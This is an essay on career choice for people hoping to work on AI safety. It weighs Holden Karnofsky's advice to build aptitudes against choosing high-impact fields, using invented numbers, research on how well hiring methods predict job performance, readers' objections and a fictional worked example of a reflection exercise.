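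80,000 Hours makes a similar claim about its skill sets and adds that it is usually better to be good at something less useful than mediocre at something very useful. Both claims concern how much careers actually differ, but someone choosing a career can act only on the differences they can foresee. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Karnofsky asked whether the "predictable variance" between causes or paths could exceed the variance in how good a person would turn out to be. He discounted the variance between causes or paths for being hard to predict, but did not do the same for the variance in how good the person would be.

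### An example with invented numbers

Some careers may do many times as much good as others, so this example uses the natural logarithm of impact. To illustrate the kind of world Karnofsky described, suppose that log-impact has a standard deviation of 1.0 among people within a category, and that the category averages have a standard deviation of 0.3. Moving up one standard deviation within a category then multiplies a person's impact by about 2.7, while moving to a category that is one standard deviation better multiplies it by about 1.35. The total variance is 1.0² + 0.3² = 1.09, of which the category explains 0.09, or about 8%.

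Suppose that early evidence about a person, such as a first performance review, has a correlation of only 0.3 with their later performance. The foreseeable spread within a category is the correlation multiplied by the actual spread, or 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.3. If the person also knows exactly how useful each category is, the foreseeable spread between categories is also 0.3. Category then matters as much as fit, even though it explains only 8% of the variance in eventual outcomes.

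Nobody knows exactly how useful each category is, so the last column of the table assumes that people's opinions about usefulness have a correlation of 0.5 with the truth.

| Correlation of early evidence with later performance | Category's share of foreseeable variance, with perfect knowledge of usefulness | The same share, with rough opinions about usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 69% |
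| 0.3 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 8% |
| 1.0 | 8% | 2% |

With these spreads, fit matters more than category as long as people can predict fit at least 0.3 times as well as usefulness. If opinions about usefulness are wild guesses, that condition is easy to meet, and Karnofsky's advice holds up well. But someone with almost no evidence about their own fit has good reason to consider usefulness, even if the differences are small. This may partly excuse 80,000 Hours for recommending both.

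The example overstates the importance of fit in one respect. A person choosing a career compares their own prospects in several fields. If some people are good at most things, those prospects will vary less than the prospects of different people within a field. If general strengths account for half the variance within categories, the remaining spread is about 0.7. Evidence about a person's relative strengths would then need a correlation of about 0.42 to matter as much as perfect knowledge of the categories.

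Taking logarithms also requires everyone's impact to be positive. Karnofsky doubts that this holds in AI. In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that any one person's work in the field may be only slightly more likely to help than to harm, though he was more confident about the combined effect of many people. If a project turns out to be harmful, being excellent at the job increases the harm, as when a brilliant fundraiser works for a reckless company. So the choice of project and employer can matter a great deal even when the choice of aptitude does not, and Karnofsky's list offers little help with choosing a project or employer.

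### How well does early success predict later success?

Nobody seems to have followed up people who passed or failed Karnofsky's on-track tests. The closest evidence comes from research on hiring. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-examined decades of studies of how well different selection methods predict job performance. They concluded that earlier researchers had overcorrected for the lack of performance data on applicants who weren't hired.

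Criteria Corp, which sells hiring tests, has tabulated the old and new correlations. The correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.42 for structured interviews, from 0.48 to 0.40 for job knowledge tests, from 0.54 to 0.33 for work samples, and from 0.51 to 0.31 for cognitive ability tests. *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance?*, an article from SIOP, the field's professional society, highlights the finding that structured interviews may be the best predictor. In a follow-up paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett and colleagues stressed that the figures vary around these averages.

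Correlations between 0.31 and 0.42 are close to the break-even point in the invented example. With perfect knowledge of usefulness, category would account for between a third and a half of the foreseeable variance. A year of real work should be more informative than an interview, which favours Karnofsky. But he wants to predict performance many years later, possibly in a different kind of organisation, while employers mostly want to know how someone will do in the job they are filling.

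Karnofsky acknowledged in the 2021 interview that it was "pretty hard to really have justified empirical beliefs about career choice", in a passage that reappears in 80,000 Hours' *Serendipity, weird bets, & cold emails that actually work* (2025). He still described promotion, enjoyment and whether the work feels sustainable as "actual predictors" of becoming really good at something. They may well be, but he based his views mostly on watching people who had succeeded.

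People's output also differs more in some occupations than in others. *How much do people differ in productivity?* (80,000 Hours, 2021) presents an informal review of research from several academic fields. In many regular jobs, the top 10% of workers produce around a quarter of the output. For scientific citations, media sales, start-up profits and similar measures, the top 10% account for between a third and almost all of the total. If output follows a log-normal distribution, the figure for regular jobs implies a spread of about 0.6, compared with 1.0 in the invented example. Early evidence would then need a correlation of 0.5, rather than 0.3, to matter as much as perfect knowledge of the categories. Karnofsky's argument is therefore probably stronger for researchers and founders than for office managers, although output is an imperfect measure of impact.

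Large differences in past output can also come from luck. A lottery produces a few huge winners, but nobody can pick them in advance. The clearest evidence 80,000 Hours found that large differences are partly predictable comes from science. Scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, predict later publications, and early-career performance predicts lifetime publications even after allowing for luck. In work like this, moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could multiply a person's expected output several times, so it may be worth switching fields for a small improvement in relative fit.

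*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict this. The review found that among scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players, exceptional young performers and world-class adults are largely different people. According to Rutgers' *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?*, the review covered more than 34,000 top performers, and in several examples about 90% of the two groups did not overlap.

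This is weaker evidence against early signs than it sounds. Suppose the elite is one person in a thousand at each age, and 10% of the young elite go on to join the adult elite. Someone in the young elite would still be a hundred times as likely as the average person to join the adult elite. The review also covers children and teenagers at the extreme top of their fields, while Karnofsky was writing about adults in their first jobs. It gives a 25-year-old good reason not to give up because someone else started faster, but it provides little evidence about whether a poor second year in government predicts a poor tenth year.

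Someone who tries three equally promising aptitudes and keeps the one with the best early results can expect about 29% more impact than someone who picks one at random, assuming a correlation of 0.3 and the spread of 1.0 from the example. At a correlation of 0.6, the gain is about 66%. Time spent on the two abandoned aptitudes reduces these gains, so it helps if the trials are short.

### Objections from readers

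About six months after first reading Karnofsky's post, one reader judged that it had probably been "net-negative" for their plans. They had taken it to mean that they could carry on more or less as normal while paying slightly more attention to skills like research and communication. They now thought this was a bad plan, and that AI alignment would very probably go unsolved if many people followed it. They wanted people to work out which skills will be needed in the future and then learn those. They also found it suspicious when someone takes career advice seriously and ends up doing roughly what that person had already planned.

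The same reader saw some sense in cautious advice for a large audience. If everyone took long shots, most would fail, and the community would have few useful people left when a crisis came. But they wanted exceptional people to hear bolder advice. They also suspected that they had since gone too far the other way and were neglecting their own long-term skills.

I think this objection is largely right about how people are likely to use the post. Someone who applies the on-track tests honestly will sometimes have to stop what they are doing. But Karnofsky also told readers to trust their instincts and discouraged them from changing course radically because of his post, which gives plenty of support to a person who wants to carry on as before. One remedy is to set a date for reconsidering, as Sarah Eustis-Guthrie, who shut down her own charity, recommends in 80,000 Hours' collection of career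 advice. Until that date, people write down their doubts and get on with the work. Then they ask whether their assumptions were right and how well they are doing.

The reader who had brought up doctorates had a different worry, that steady specialisation prepares people poorly for a crisis. If a crisis over AI will mostly require people who can drop everything, practising on smaller emergencies now might be better than spending 5 to 20 years becoming world-class at something. Someone absorbed in a narrow job might also miss a great opportunity.

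Karnofsky expected openings for people with large audiences and people who had spent years working with large AI models, as well as those in senior posts. He did not think people needed to practise dropping everything, though he thought they should avoid becoming too attached to their current job. He also thought that fields where newcomers can reach the top unusually quickly could be an excellent choice. Another commenter thought that people do get better with practice at spotting strange opportunities and acting on them. They also noted that the successful cryptocurrency traders they knew of had already been excellent at something relevant, so the example does not clearly favour the generalist.

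In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Karnofsky took flexibility more seriously than this exchange suggests. He told Wiblin that being ready to switch jobs is "super valuable" and very hard. It takes savings, a willingness to accept lower pay and perhaps move house, and enough contact with other longtermists not to feel lost among them. He thought that a respected person in an unrelated job who was truly ready to switch probably had a higher expected impact than someone struggling to keep a job that people on the EA Forum admire.

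If the crisis comes in three years, a person who joins a government department today will probably still be fairly junior, and their willingness to move may matter more than their rank. If it comes in fifteen years, the specialist will have had time to reach a position of influence. Since nobody knows when it will come, careers with slow promotion look like a somewhat worse bet for new entrants than they did in 2021.

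The doubts about doctorates and medical degrees also apply to conventional success in general. But they rest on the regrets of one reader's acquaintances, and regret does not show that someone was bad at the work. A good doctor may still wish they had spent those years on something else.

One commenter gave a more useful reply, separating the credential from the signs of progress that may accompany it. They suggested asking whether you are constantly working near the limit of what you know how to do, and whether you have some skill at which your colleagues struggle to name anyone better. The second question is about as close as most people can get to estimating N. Both questions also help to interpret a promotion, which may have more to do with the employer's rapid growth than with the person promoted.

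### An hour with the framework

In April 2022, a participant in effective altruism published *Reflect on Your Career Aptitudes (Exercise)*, having used it at a conference of the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative. It is for students and people early in their careers, and takes 45 to 60 minutes. There are eight prompts of about five minutes each, in four parts:

- Participants name the most important problems for reducing existential risk, then imagine that someone has solved them and ask what skills that took.
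- They describe a much more skilled version of themselves in five years' time. A genie then grants them those skills and no others, and they say what is still missing.
- They list what they are excellent at now, or could become excellent at.
- They choose which skills to develop, think of cheap ways to test them over the next few weeks, and name people they could realistically ask for advice.

Karnofsky suggested starting with what a person might be great at, while participants here start with the problems and work back to the skills. This provides some of what the disappointed reader wanted. Participants do not need to have read the nine categories, and the exercise has no equivalent of the on-track tests. The author hoped only that a participant might notice one of their own assumptions or come away with a new question.

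Ruth, an invented participant, is 27 and has spent three years coordinating building projects for a housing association. She has a mathematics degree, reads about AI safety in the evenings, and thinks of herself as a future researcher.

For the first part, Ruth writes that AI companies release models before outside testers have had time to examine them. When she imagines the problem solved, she pictures people who designed good tests and officials who required them, but also someone who got three organisations to agree on a timetable and keep to it. Her future self leads a team of testers and knows a lot of statistics. After the genie's visit, she realises she still knows nobody at an AI company who would return her calls.

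Ruth finds the third part easier. She is very good at getting contractors to finish on time and at calming tenants when work runs late. Her mathematics is rusty, but in the fourth part she writes that she most wants to develop research skills, and notices that this is mainly because she admires researchers. As tests, she decides to write a critique of a published safety evaluation and organise a one-day workshop for a local AI safety group. She also decides to ask her manager how she compares with other coordinators, and to contact a project manager at a testing organisation.

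A month later, the workshop has gone well, and her manager says she is one of the two best coordinators the association has had. The critique is only half finished after three weekends, but a researcher who read the draft thought one of its points was new. Minimising N suggests project management, because many of the people completing technical research fellowships this year would be stronger candidates than her for a research job, while fewer people can run a project and also follow the mathematics.

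However, her evidence covers three years of work in one aptitude and only three weekends in the other, and talented researchers also leave drafts unfinished. A sensible plan would be to apply for project management jobs at organisations that test AI models, keep writing one day a week, and reconsider in six months. The hour of reflection has given her two reasonable guesses and some easy ways to check them, but she will have to apply to find out whether anyone will hire her.

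### Does every skill now have a use?

In an 80,000 Hours interview published in October 2025, Karnofsky was more encouraging about the chances of someone like Ruth. He said that "whatever your skills are, there is probably a way to use them" to help AI go better, and that it was "insane" for concerned people not to have at least looked for a job in the field. Five years earlier, funders had most wanted people who could turn a vague idea into an organisation. By 2025, many jobs came with a manager, a defined task and a fair performance review. If he is right, people can get the kind of feedback he valued in 2021 without leaving AI safety.

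He was responding to a request for an inspiring call to arms, and was more careful elsewhere in the conversation. He agreed with Wiblin that most people could not get a job at Anthropic or a similar organisation at any given moment, if only because of where they live or their stage of life. He gave Anthropic's legal team as an example of important work outside the usual specialities, but a company needs a limited number of lawyers.

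Hiring in 2026 is so selective that Karnofsky's claim is misleading for many beginners. Many research fellowships reject nearly all their applicants, and some still leave places unfilled. Vacancies for generalists reportedly attract hundreds of applications, almost none of which meet the employer's expectations. MATS found that the field is short of supervisors, so people with useful skills can find that nobody has time to train them. The claim is much closer to the truth for an experienced security engineer or head of operations than for a new graduate with the same aptitude.

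Selective hiring also makes rejections hard to interpret. Suppose a strong candidate has a 15% chance of getting into any one fellowship, a weak candidate has a 1% chance, and the decisions are independent. About 44% of strong candidates and 95% of weak ones would be rejected five times in a row. Someone who initially thought they were equally likely to be strong or weak should still think they have about a one in three chance of being strong. They would probably learn more from a year of similar work for an ordinary employer, though beginners in software may now struggle to find such work too.
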